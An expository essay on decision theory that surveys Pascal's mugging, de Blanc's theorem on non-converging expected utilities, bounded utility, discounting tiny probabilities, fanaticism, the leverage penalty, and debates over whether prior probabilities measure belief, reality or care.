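The computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced the arrow notation. One arrow means exponentiation, which is repeated multiplication, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of only four threes is already a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. With four arrows, even the height of the tower is far too large to write down.

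A few lines of code can specify 3↑↑↑↑3. The rest of the stranger's story needs a longer program than the English suggests, because it has to describe another universe, its laws and the stranger's motives. If this takes a million bits, the story's weight is 2^−1,000,000, or about 10^−301,030. Multiplying a number by this weight removes about 301,030 of its digits, which hardly shortens a number with 3.6 trillion digits, let alone 3↑↑↑↑3. The expected number of deaths is still enormous, so a person who maximises expected utility and counts every life equally seems obliged to pay.

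A common answer to Pascal's original wager is that other gods might reward unbelief, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a similar "many muggers" response: one can discount the stranger's offer if many other possibilities are symmetric with it. For instance, paying him might cause the deaths instead of preventing them. Yudkowsky doubts that such possibilities cancel exactly, because the stranger's words are at least slight evidence about what he will do. If they make one possibility more probable than its opposite by even one part in a googol (10^100), the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 still outweighs everything else.

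The puzzle requires stakes this extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it with a mugger who offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness, but Yudkowsky would give that mugger's claim a probability below one in 10^18. Yudkowsky also regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any high-stakes appeal, even if its probability isn't low.

### De Blanc's theorem

The mugger isn't essential, because the same hypotheses are in the prior whether or not anyone mentions them. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that can put whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back each time. It has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

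- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- A computer can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities from the function's program.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is never below that of some computable function that has no upper limit.

He proves that the sum for the new input's expected utility then never settles on a value.

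The proof works by finding hypotheses whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. With all programs numbered, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for the new input, ignoring those that never finish. Like the busy beaver numbers, B(n) exceeds any computable function of n for infinitely many n.

Each program can be converted into a hypothesis that fits the data. The converted program repeats all the known results. For the new input, it runs the original program, gets some number N, and searches for an outcome with a utility of at least N in absolute value. A computer can do the conversion, so it can also calculate a number q(n) such that the hypotheses made from the first n programs all have weights of at least 1/q(n). B(n) is greater than q(n) for infinitely many values of n. For each of these values, some hypothesis has a weight of at least 1/q(n)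 and a utility greater than q(n) in absolute value, so it changes the sum by more than 1. Because this happens infinitely often, the sum can't converge.

A computable utility function therefore gives well-defined expected utilities under such a prior only if it is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed limits. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly, like AIXI. If such an agent's utility is a computable function of its observations with no upper or lower limit, every policy has an undefined expected utility. Expected utility then gives no basis for comparing paying the mugger with refusing, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone should pay.

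De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. Utility could depend on something other than the agent's observations, as it does for people who care about their families and not just about seeing them, although the problem might recur in another form. Utility could also be uncomputable. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's observations has no upper limit but a finite expected value, though few people would want to maximize it.

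Another option is to consider fewer hypotheses, or to give less weight to programs that need a lot of time or memory. Yudkowsky worried in 2007 that penalizing such programs would distort ordinary beliefs. Lights on a painted backdrop take far less computing to simulate than real galaxies, so a reasoner with such a prior might conclude that the night sky is painted. De Blanc thinks limiting utility may be the simplest solution.

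### Putting a limit on utility

Suppose no outcome can be more than 10^15 times as valuable as saving one life. If the mugger has a 10^−20 chance of telling the truth, his offer is worth at most 10^−5 of a life, whatever number he names. The same five dollars would save a thousandth of a life at a charity that saves a life for $5,000, which is at least a hundred times better.

Many people's preferences seem to level off in this way. Alex Mennen, who criticised unbounded utility in 2017, imagines a choice between a certain future with 10^100 long and happy lives and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 of them and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If every life counts equally, the gamble has ten times the expected value, but he thinks almost everyone would refuse it. Distrust of tiny probabilities can't explain the refusal, because the probabilities here are ordinary.

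Another argument comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, which imply a bounded utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms allow an unbounded one, but guarantee correct rankings only for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Under a universal prior, almost any action has infinitely many possible outcomes.

However, a limit can make people refuse what looks like a very good deal. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a series of trades, each of which makes a happy life ten times longer but lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%, and anyone who doesn't get it dies immediately. Each trade looks attractive, but someone who starts with one certain year and makes 50,000 trades is almost certain to die at once, with less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

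A person with a bounded utility function should stop trading early. If t years of life have a utility of t/(t + 1,000,000), which is always below 1, they should make nine trades and refuse the tenth. This leaves them a 99.1% chance of a billion years, but they should also refuse another 0.1% of risk for a trillion more years, or even for 3↑↑↑3 more.

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects faces this kind of difficulty. A theory that approves of all 50,000 trades is *reckless*, because it gives up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a huge gain. One that stops after the ninth is *timid*, because it can pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only way to approve of each trade but not of all of them together is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better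 than C, then A is better than C.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A person could instead leave utility unlimited and ignore any probability below some threshold. Philosophers call this *Nicolausian discounting*, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It differs from Cournot's principle, which is about what will happen, because someone can accept that an event is possible and still ignore it when deciding.

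*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends the idea by considering how often a gamble could pay off. Suppose a mugger offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with a probability of 10^−21 that he can and will do it. Someone who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that none of them paid off would be 99.9999999998%. Expected value is a good guide to the average result of many similar gambles, but nobody lives long enough to take this gamble enough times for that to apply.

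This is a reason for one person to care less about the expected value of such offers, but it doesn't supply a threshold. If 10^21 people on different planets each accepted one offer, and their chances were independent, at least one offer would probably succeed. The two sides disagree partly about whether a person should think about their own lifetime or about everyone in a similar position.

The effect of a threshold also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of catastrophe per century is about one in five billion per minute. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would take the risk seriously over a century but ignore it in each minute. Each sequence of forty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a trillion, so a person who considered the sequences separately would ignore every possible outcome.

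One can avoid these absurd results by grouping similar outcomes and applying the threshold to a whole plan, such as always wearing a seat belt. But this requires a rule for which outcomes to group. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any such rule either produces verdicts as extreme as those the threshold was meant to prevent or leads to circular preferences.

### Is fanaticism irrational?

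Recent philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that, however small the chance of winning, a gamble is better than any modest sure thing if the prize is large enough. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) finds it extremely counterintuitive to prefer research that will almost certainly achieve nothing over saving a moderate number of lives for certain.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Those who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs, and they must either treat some gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices can also depend on events they cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt. For example, if utility has an upper limit and enough people lived happy lives in the past, total utility could already be so close to the limit that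 saving a million people today would add almost nothing.

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) describes a case in which such distant facts do seem relevant. A black hole is about to destroy life on Earth, and there is time to build only one of two spacecraft. Two theories of physics are equally likely. If the first is true, only design 1 will work, and the universe also contains millions of other civilisations. If the second is true, only design 2 will work, and we are probably alone. Both designs give every person the same chance of survival. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer design 2, even at some extra cost, because intelligent life will then very probably exist somewhere whichever theory is true.

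Unlimited prizes also allow gambles that are better than any of their own possible results, if the prizes form an endless list and their values increase fast enough. Suppose someone tosses a blue coin until it lands tails. Option A pays prize 2 if the first tails comes on the first toss, prize 3 if it comes on the second, and so on. Option B always pays one prize higher. But anyone who chooses B can later swap the prize for a gamble on a green coin, which pays prize 1 if the first tails comes on the first toss, prize 2 if it comes on the second, and so on.

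A fanatic who chose B would always swap the prize for the green gamble, because the gamble is better than any single prize. Knowing this in advance, the fanatic compares A with the green gamble and chooses A. A is certain to turn out worse than choosing B and keeping the prize.

Tarsney concludes that reason requires neither fanaticism nor its rejection, since opposing fanaticism in every case also leads to circular preferences. Rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most thorough versions of each view. He adds that in practice even people who reject fanaticism must very often rank their options by expected value, because the rest of the world is so uncertain. This view seems to fit the evidence better than either extreme, but it doesn't settle whether to pay the mugger.

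### The leverage penalty

Limits and thresholds change a person's decision rule but not their prior. The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. In a world of N people, very few can decide the fate of all the others. If only one person can, someone picked at random has a 1/N chance of being that person. Hanson's *leverage penalty* therefore divides the prior of any hypothesis that gives you such power by the number of people you could affect if it were true.

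The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number. If he says he can kill N people, the penalty divides the probability by N and the stakes multiply the expected loss by N, so the two cancel.

The penalty resembles the one a universal prior applies for the length of a locator. But "the person the mugger speaks to" may be a short locator even in an enormous world, whereas Hanson's argument treats all N people equally.

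### Pascal's Muggle

The title of *Pascal's Muggle* refers to someone who applies the leverage penalty so strictly that no evidence can change their mind. This time the mugger offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives. The listener gives this a prior probability of about one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows an image of himself at the controls of the simulation. The listener accepts that the mugger has strange powers, but remains completely sure that he won't save a googolplex of people.

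The listener would need about 3.3 googol bits of evidence to make the claim as likely as not. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could never favour any claim by more than 10^(10^26) to one, a limit he intends as absurdly generous. Long before the evidence got that strong, it would be more likely that the listener's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false experience. A prior of one in a googolplex isn't zero, but no human could gather enough evidence to overcome it.

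The same prior would interfere with ordinary science. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, as long as we don't destroy ourselves first. The equations therefore imply that people alive now have enormous influence. A strict user of the leverage penalty would have to reject the equations, however well they fit the data, because of what they would let someone do in the distant future.

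Much smaller numbers don't cause this trouble. Yudkowsky takes 10^80 as a rough figure for the centuries of life that the reachable universe could support if all goes well. About 10^11 human beings have ever lived, for a century or less each, and whether those later lives ever exist may depend on them. Allow each later life to have up to ten such decisive influences on it. The prior probability of being one of the early people is then at most

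10 × 10^11 / 10^80 = 10^−68.

A factor of 10^68 corresponds to about 226 bits. Yudkowsky estimates that around a million bits of visual information reach the brain each second. Not all of it is relevant, but a person only needs experiences that are 10^68 times more common among early humans than among everyone else. If the world is as it appears, looking around a room on Earth and remembering one's life is enough.

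Once someone believes that they are an early human, it takes little more to believe that they have an unusual role among early humans. If 10,000 of the 10^11 early humans make a major contribution to preventing human extinction, being one of them takes about 23 more bits. Someone who finds this role too special to believe in should have found it much harder to believe that they lived on Earth.

The calculation assumes that such experiences are rare. If simulations of early humans outnumbered the originals by 10^20 to one, a person's expected influence would be about 10^20 times smaller, though it might still be large. The leverage penalty gives no special reason to believe in these simulations, because the evidence for being an early human is strong enough without them. With a googolplex of people, by contrast, false experiences that match one's own would vastly outnumber genuine cases of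 such influence.

Yudkowsky also found that the Muggle can take the torn sky into account when deciding what to do. If the evidence favours the mugger's story by a billion to one, its probability rises from 1/N to 10^9/N. Multiplying that by N lives gives an expected benefit of a billion lives, so the Muggle should hand over the five dollars while remaining certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this state of mind suspicious, and would prefer to reconsider the prior if he saw the sky open.

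### Why complexity still has to count

The leverage penalty can't replace the complexity penalty. Suppose the prior of "I can save N people" is 1/N for every number N. Each of these infinitely many hypotheses adds one expected life, so the total has no limit. The probabilities also add up to infinity. A mugger could repeatedly take money from such a reasoner by offering to save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny, since the probability would rise to 500/3↑↑↑3 and a penny would still buy one expected life.

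With both penalties, a hypothesis with a K-bit code that lets someone save N people has a probability of about 2^−K × 1/N. It adds

2^−K × (1/N) × N = 2^−K

to the expected number of lives. These amounts add up to at most 1 for the same reason that the weights do. Each hypothesis once again adds no more than its own complexity weight, which is what made predictions converge.

Yudkowsky was unsure whether the two penalties fitted together, because one concerns descriptions and the other people. He could imagine a reality in which they did, with each world's share of "reality fluid" divided among its inhabitants. But he called the proposal weak even by his own standards and worried that it might have crazy implications for reasoning about observers. He later relabelled the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

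### Objections from 2017

Mennen argued in December 2017 that people who refuse to pay the mugger don't actually hold such tiny probabilities. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and adds that, if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unlikely claim X is also true. Later, a third party offers a bet on X at very good odds. Many people would take the mugger's remark into account. But someone with a strict leverage penalty would have to ignore it, because the remark matters only if the mugger is telling the truth. In Mennen's view, people refuse to pay because their utility is bounded, and they use the penalty to try to justify refusing without admitting that bound.

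Mowshowitz (2017), in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, calls the penalty "a crude hack" that adjusts the probabilities because the utilities seem fixed. He would refuse to pay at first, because if people paid anyone who named a large enough number, more strangers would name large numbers, just as robbers carry guns because people hand over money to robbers with guns. He would pay once the sky had opened, since anyone with such powers could get five dollars more easily than by lying.

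A commenter objected that the harm from encouraging liars is tiny compared with a googolplex of lives, so it can outweigh the offer only if the offer is already extremely unlikely to be genuine. Mowshowitz replied that correlated decisions in other worlds might also count, but he accepted that, before any mugger appears, he does assign a probability that low to a genuine one without evidence. So his policy seems to need something like the leverage penalty after all.

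Mennen's other objection also uses policies. In it, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and a real Matrix Lord will approach only one of them and kill the rest if that one refuses to pay. Before anyone knows which copy will meet him, all the copies can choose the same policy. The penalty can't be justified here by the low probability that you are the copy he approaches, because the policy applies to whichever copy that is.

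Other readers answered that one should compare this with a world that has just as many copies and no Matrix Lords, but where liars approach some of the copies. That world is much more probable, and a policy of paying would waste an enormous amount of money there. Mennen, in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, accepts the point but adds an even larger world, in which 3↑↑↑3 copies each meet a real Matrix Lord. His opponents can reply with an equally large world full of liars, and he can then enlarge the world again.

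Mennen compares this exchange to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on where one stops. The leverage argument compares people within a world of a given size, but it gives no reason to think the expected size of the world is finite. If it is infinite and every life counts equally, the expected utilities still don't converge. Mennen therefore withdraws his earlier conclusion that someone who counts every life equally should pay.

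Mennen allows that counting lives equally would be more defensible if all experiences shared a fixed total measure. If you think your own share is 10^−100 of the total, the mugger can't control experiences with more than 10^100 times your share unless your share is smaller than you think. If you think there is less than a 10^−100 chance that it is as small as his story requires, you can refuse to pay, and naming a larger number won't help him. But Mennen sees no strong reason to believe that such a measure exists as a physical fact. He asks why, without one, it should matter so much where in the universe an experience happens.

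## What the weights stand for

Mennen's question about experiences also applies to whole worlds. The arithmetic is the same whatever a world's weight stands for, but the interpretation affects which prior a person has reason to adopt and what it means for a scenario to have weight when nobody expects it.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai describes four interpretations of the weights, all of which he had considered or held at some point. The table applies each one to the hypothesis that the sun will never rise after today, assuming the hypothesis now has a weight of one in a million.

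| Reading | What a world's weight measures | What the weight of one in a million means |
|---|---|---|
| One real world | Belief that this world is the real one | There will almost certainly be no dark morning anywhere |
| Many real worlds | Belief that one is in this world | Some people will wake to a dark morning, but you are almost certainly not one of them |
| Reality fluid | How real this world is | The dark morning will happen, but it has only a millionth of the total reality |
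| Caring | How much one cares about this world | The dark morning will happen and is as real as any other, but it gets a millionth of your concern |

All four readings lead to the same bets on tomorrow's sunrise, because expected utility depends only on the size of the weights. One reader therefore asked why probabilities need an interpretation. Dai answered that the readings suggest different ways to look for the right prior and different decision theories. Another reader suspected that people who hold different readings just use "real" differently, to mean "in the world I'm in", "possible", "likely" or "important to me".

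### An arbitrary starting point

Dai finds something arbitrary in every reading. If only one possible world is real, nothing explains why it is this one. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would also be very lucky to be here. Before observing anything, we don't know what process made one world real, so we have no basis for giving any world more weight than another. The reality-fluid reading has much the same problem, since nothing explains why some worlds are more real than others.

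Weights cannot be equal if there is a world for every whole number, for the same reason that nobody can be equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers. This is a problem if all possible worlds are real and the weights express uncertainty about which one we are in, because equal weights then seem the only fair choice. Some readers suggested spreading the weight continuously, as one can over the numbers between 0 and 1, but others pointed out that this requires a choice of scale. For squares with sides of up to one metre, spreading the weight evenly over side length puts half of it on squares with sides under 50 centimetres, while spreading it evenly over area puts only a quarter there.

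A prior held before observing anything should express complete ignorance, but Dai sees no way to specify one without adding information. Anyone who examined a universal prior could infer which universal machine it uses, and he asks where that information came from. Evolution may have built useful assumptions into our genes, but we can trust them only to the extent that natural selection works like Bayesian updating, and then natural selection would need a starting prior too.

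Caring about some worlds more than others is arbitrary too, but people may have arbitrary values. For this reason Dai leans towards the caring reading, though he concedes that it may just add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values". The caring reading also fits well with *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses in advance the best plan for responding to every possible observation, instead of updating on each observation and then choosing.

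### Care and influence

On the caring reading, someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads cares equally about the versions of themselves who will see heads and those who will see tails. One reader asked about an altruist who has seen tails but still cares about people in the worlds where the coin landed heads. The altruist should now be almost certain of tails, and this certainty can't be a lack of concern for the heads worlds.

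The reply was that a probability combines how much one cares about a world with how much one can influence it. The altruist still cares as much about the heads worlds after seeing tails, but can no longer do anything to help the people in them. On this view, prior weight is a degree of care, and an observation matters to a decision because one learns from it which worlds the choice can still affect. Conditionalization leads to the same decisions by setting the weight of the heads worlds to zero.

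People can also care about worlds in ways that no probability captures. Suppose two worlds exist. A person who wants as many chocolate bars as possible across both acts like someone who gives each world a 50% chance of being the real one. Another person might want to maximise the number of bars in one world *multiplied* by the number in the other. An extra bar in the first world is then worth five units if the second world has five bars, and nothing if it has none. This preference is hard to describe as uncertainty about which world is real, because the value of a bar in one world depends on how many bars the other has.

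### Why not care about the worlds where one wins?

A critic of the caring reading objected that it reduces the disagreement between a creationist and an atheist to a difference of taste. If no fact determines which world is real, the critic argued, the most pleasant choice would be a prior on which everything turns out as one wishes. A defender replied that people can't adopt such a prior just because it is pleasant, since they already care about worlds where things go badly and want to improve them. Changing their utility function to give every outcome infinite utility wouldn't make them better off either.

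The critic still asked why anyone should worry about the difficult worlds when infinitely many possible worlds go well without any effort. In other possible worlds, people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they paint red. The critic used to favour simple worlds because decisions based on them work, but the critic was then assuming that the one real world was simple.

The defender then asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, since you would win in some of them. If you wouldn't, the defender argued, you already care more about simple worlds. The critic called this a good point.

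The test shows that most people don't have a wishful prior, but not that having one would be a mistake. The critic also recalled wishing for things when younger and not getting them, which seemed to be evidence about which worlds to expect. But, as with the sun that stops rising on a named date, a world where the next wish comes true can fit the same record, so only the prior counts against it.

### Caring about quantum branches

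The philosopher Hilary Greaves had already proposed a *caring measure* for a more limited case. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results makes the universe branch, with each result occurring in some branch. Greaves argued in 2004 that someone who accepts this has no reason to be uncertain beforehand about which result will occur, because they all will. She held that the branch weights instead measure how much the person should care about their future self in each branch.

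Dai's weights cover every possible world, whereas Greaves's cover the branches of a single universe, for which there is a candidate for the right weights in physics. In quantum theory each branch has an amplitude, and under the Born rule its weight is the square of the amplitude's size. Two branches with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 have weights of 0.36 and 0.64. If the second divides into two equal branches, each has a weight of 0.32, so their total is still 0.64. If the weight were the fourth power of the amplitude's size instead, the total would fall from 0.41 to 0.20 just because the branch had divided.

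David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that rational preferences must follow the Born weights. No similar argument covers all possible worlds. One of Dai's readers thought the consistency of the Born rule offered some hope of an objective weighting, but had never seen anyone try to weigh quantum worlds against worlds where quantum mechanics is false.

Both versions of the caring reading also have to explain why observed frequencies matter. Coins land heads about half the time, and another reader asked Dai whether accepting the caring reading meant giving up the idea that this regularity means anything. Physicists believe quantum theory because results occur with the frequencies it predicts, and it isn't obvious why this agreement should support a rule about what to care about.

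### Is anticipation a guide to the prior?

Participants in online discussions in 2010 and 2011 explicitly contrasted prior weight with anticipation. One discussion concerned "rescue simulations", in which a future AI system that wished past suffering had never happened would rerun history in simulation and avert the disasters. Someone asked how confident a person in danger should be that they are in such a simulation and have nothing to fear.

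One participant answered that anticipation was the wrong thing to consult. In this view, evolution equipped people to anticipate ordinary physical events because their ancestors survived by planning for them, so nobody has an instinct for anticipating rescue by a simulator. The lack of that feeling doesn't make the simulations improbable if someone builds them. Anticipation reflects a person's prior only roughly, and it is sometimes systematically wrong.

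A comment under *tl;dr*, a post about a thought experiment with copied people, expresses the same view and adds that "observations update anticipation, not probability". Here, "probability" means the fixed prior weights used to choose a plan. An observation determines which part of the plan a person carries out and changes what they expect to happen, but it doesn't change the weights.

The participant who began this line of argument was uneasy about where it led. If people think in terms of physical laws only because their ancestors evolved to care about a world with those laws, then evolution seems to explain particle physics, which the participant said couldn't be right. Someone else asked about rabbits and plants, whose bodies also suit some outcomes better than others, in line with ordinary probability, even though rabbits aren't very clever and plants have no brains. The answer was that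 all these organisms evolved under the same physics and the same measure of outcomes. This seems to concede that the measure existed before anyone cared about anything.

Critics defended that position by arguing that physics already supplies a canonical measure, because the Born weights have symmetries that other weights lack. They added that creatures whose anticipations match this measure make better decisions, so most evolved creatures have anticipations that match. But "most" means most *by the same measure*. By a measure weighted towards lottery winners, most creatures that expected to win would do well.

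One critic tried to avoid this circle with a version of many-worlds theory called *mangled worlds*, in which branches with too little weight cease to exist. If someone planned by the tenth power of the amplitude instead of the square, there would soon be no surviving branches in which their plans worked. The other side replied that not everyone cares about what happens in this world, and by then the two sides no longer disagreed about physics.

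They did agree that nobody can win a lottery by deciding to care only about the branches where they win. The proponent's reason was that people can't change their preferences, because the new ones would no longer be theirs. A critic answered that preferences change gradually throughout life, so a superintelligence could slowly alter him until he cared mostly about the versions of himself who won each day's lottery. He would still expect to be severely disappointed by every draw.

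This is a good objection to treating anticipation as nothing more than care. A defender could say that the critic makes this forecast with his present weights and his altered self would make a different one. But then the defender has to say that the altered self, after losing for a thousand days, is not mistaken about anything when he expects to win tomorrow.

### Reality fluid under another name

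The same dispute continued in the comments on *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, where a critic asked where the prior exists. If it is in a person's brain, the critic asked, how can something so small hold beliefs about every particle in the universe, and which part should one adjust to win the lottery? If it is universal, the critic argued, it is just reality fluid under another name.

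The defender replied that the prior consists of the expectations one *ought* to have. On this view, reality is roughly what a Bayesian superintelligence would conclude from everything humans know and have observed. No one can state it completely, and people learn its details gradually, as they do with morality. A person can't win the lottery by changing their mind about it, any more than they can make theft right by approving of it. The critic still saw no difference between this idea and reality fluid. The defender admitted that the idea explained little by itself, and compared it to saying that a Boeing 747 is made of atoms.

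The critic seems to be right. If the correct expectations are the same for everyone and don't depend on anyone's opinion, they serve the purpose reality fluid was meant to serve. The defender avoids only the claim that the fluid is a physical substance.

But the defender's distinction between what people feel and what they should expect is useful. Anticipated measure is a calculated share of the weight, so a scenario can have a large anticipated measure even if nobody feels that it is coming, as when the passengers on a damaged ship all feel safe. The defender's warning applies to someone who dismisses rescue simulations because they don't *feel* likely, but not to someone who has worked out that such simulations have little weight.

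### Paying for the future in chocolate

*Subjective anticipation as a decision process* proposes replacing questions about anticipation with questions about trade-offs. If experimenters are going to copy you, merge you with a copy or erase your memory, you might wonder whether to expect to be a particular person afterwards. Under this proposal, you would instead ask how many chocolate bars that person would have to receive for you to give up one now.

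The proposal came from imagining two identical copies, one of whom is about to die. Its author would give up a chocolate bar now so that the survivor could have two, but wouldn't do this for a stranger. Someone might give chocolate to a copy just because they like him, which complicates the test, so the author suggests making the chocolate a prize in a competitive game to get people to think selfishly. Even then, the test moves the problem into the utility function without solving it.

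One commenter objected to giving up so easily, arguing that a person who goes through a copying experiment many times will remember how often each result occurred, so there should be a fact about what to expect. Dai answered with an example. In each round, experimenters make two copies, B and C, of a person called A. Each of the three guesses whether they are A and then learns the answer. The experimenters then copy all three again, give cake to the new copy of anyone who guessed correctly, and delete everyone except the original A.

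After 100 rounds, the survivor remembers being A every time. But if everyone guesses "A", only one person eats cake in each round, whereas two do if everyone guesses "not A". A remembered frequency of 100% is therefore a poor guide to betting. The commenter objected that deleting people to change the frequency was cheating. Among all those who learn their label, only a third learn that they are A.

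The follow-up post, *tl;dr*, applies the chocolate test to a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If the author wins, a machine will make a trillion copies of him, let them enjoy the news, and merge them back into one person. He assumes that his present self cares about the average welfare of his future copies, that each copy is selfish, and that the self-indication assumption is correct.

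Before the draw, he wouldn't give up a bar in exchange for every copy getting two if he wins, since the expected return is only two millionths of a bar. After the draw and any copying, but before he learns the result, he thinks he has almost certainly won. If he won, there are a trillion of him, which outweighs the million-to-one odds against winning by a factor of a million. He would now give up a bar to receive two if he has won. His earlier self would have given up some chocolate to prevent this trade, so a trader could take chocolate from both.

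The author concludes that his intuitions were badly wrong, but the test showed where they conflict. His earlier self averages over a trillion winning copies, so it gives them no more weight than one person. His later self gives each copy separate weight when judging whether he has won.

### Bets that stop making sense

Matolcsi reaches a more radical conclusion in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He doubts that any formal prior can define probability, for reasons that include the choice of universal machine and the possibility of malign simulators. He is more sympathetic to defining it by bets. On that definition, if someone would bet on rain at 30% odds but not at 40%, and is indifferent at 37%, their probability of rain is 37%.

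Money is a poor stake for such bets. A bet that costs $1 now and pays $20 if there is hyperinflation looks good to someone who gives hyperinflation a 10% chance, but after hyperinflation $20 might buy almost nothing. Matolcsi also considers bets on whether aliens exist. If they do, humanity may get a smaller share of the universe, which changes how much good a dollar can do.

He next tries betting with pleasant experiences. Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can choose a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a random number between 0 and 1 comes out below p. The value of p that leaves her indifferent is her probability of heads. Always choosing heads gets her half a piece on average. If eating two pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, always choosing the random number is worth

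½ × p + ½ × 2p = 1.5p,

so she is indifferent when p is 1/3. But suppose she thinks that repeating an identical, forgotten experience adds nothing. After tails, what matters is the chance of getting at least one piece, which is 1 − (1 − p)². The random number is then worth

½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²),

and setting this equal to ½ gives a p of about 0.382. Her probability that a coin landed heads therefore depends on how much she values chocolate she has forgotten.

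Matolcsi's best candidate for a stake is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. This stake gives Beauty a probability of 1/3 and works well for questions about inflation. It fails when the question is whether we are in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. If the question is how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that is already full of them.

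Matolcsi assumes that the world is material and not a simulation when he uses probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain. For questions about simulations or miracles, he refuses to give a probability and asks what decision depends on the answer.

### Objections to dropping probabilities

Several readers of *Probabilities are not the right concept* thought it had shown only that some definitions of probability fail. One argued that people should have reasons for betting as they do, and that a definition in terms of bets leaves these reasons out. The definition also excludes imprecise probabilities without argument, because it assumes that everyone has a single point of indifference.

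Another reader objected to treating a probability as a guess at the probability Solomonoff induction would give. After seeing the first thousand binary digits of pi, an ideal predictor would be almost certain of the next one. A person who can't work out the digit should assign 50% to each value, even though they know the ideal predictor's probability is close to 0% or 100%. Someone estimating the chance that Bigfoot is in the next room is guessing whether Bigfoot is there, not what probability an ideal predictor would assign.

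The chocolate calculation also relies on an undefined probability. Both formulas multiply by ½ because the coin is fair. Beauty's views about forgotten chocolate change how she bets after waking, but they don't change that ½. A third reader doubted that the case where repetition adds nothing could arise for humans, since quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying and no one can have exactly the same experience twice.

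One reader defended the view that probabilities are caring measures. Another replied that the word "caring" was confusing. He expects the sun to rise because he finds the principles behind induction convincing, not because he cares more about worlds where it rises. The defender answered that people may one day be able to control the sun, and the probability of a sunrise would then depend entirely on their values. But this confuses the power to cause an event with the freedom to choose what to believe about it. A person with their hand on a light switch can accurately predict whether the room will be lit because they can decide whether it will be.

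### An allocation of care

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi offers an alternative to probabilities and denies that any "reality fluid" makes some worlds more real than others. On his view, taking an umbrella helps the versions of him who will meet rain and inconveniences the rest, and he decides how much each version matters. He expects to refine these judgements over time, as he does his moral views.

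He divides his concern among many ways of weighting worlds and moments, and no weighting can contribute more to his total utility than its share. Suppose 2% of his concern goes to a weighting that covers the whole universe. That share stays at 2% even if astronomers discover a hundred times as many stars. Likewise, a religion with a share of 1 in 10,000 can't dominate his decisions by promising an infinite reward.

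He divides only about 0.1% of his concern among worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their laws. He divides the rest using weightings he calls mystical, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. He thinks a purely mathematical prior is a kind of cheating, because people find simple laws appealing only after seeing how well physics works.

He still acts almost entirely as if the world ran on simple laws, because the world looks that way. A world chosen for drama might instead have dragons that defy gravity. He guesses that only one part in a thousand of his influence on such worlds would come through people who see an orderly universe, and he cuts that to a quarter of its value because the connection seems contrived. The mystical weightings then contribute 99.9% × 0.1% × ¼, or about 0.025%, against 0.1% for the simple ones, so 80% of his influence is on the simple worlds and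 20% is on the mystical ones.

A Bayesian would get the same 80% for simple worlds from a prior of 0.1% and a likelihood of one in 4,000 for order in a mystical world. So far, Matolcsi has replaced the word "probability" but kept Bayes's rule. His next two steps have no counterpart in Bayes's rule. He lowers the weight on mystical worlds from 20% to 10% because people alive today seem unusually able to shape the future of a simple world, and then to 1% because he has little idea how to do good in a mystical one. He admits that all these numbers are made up.

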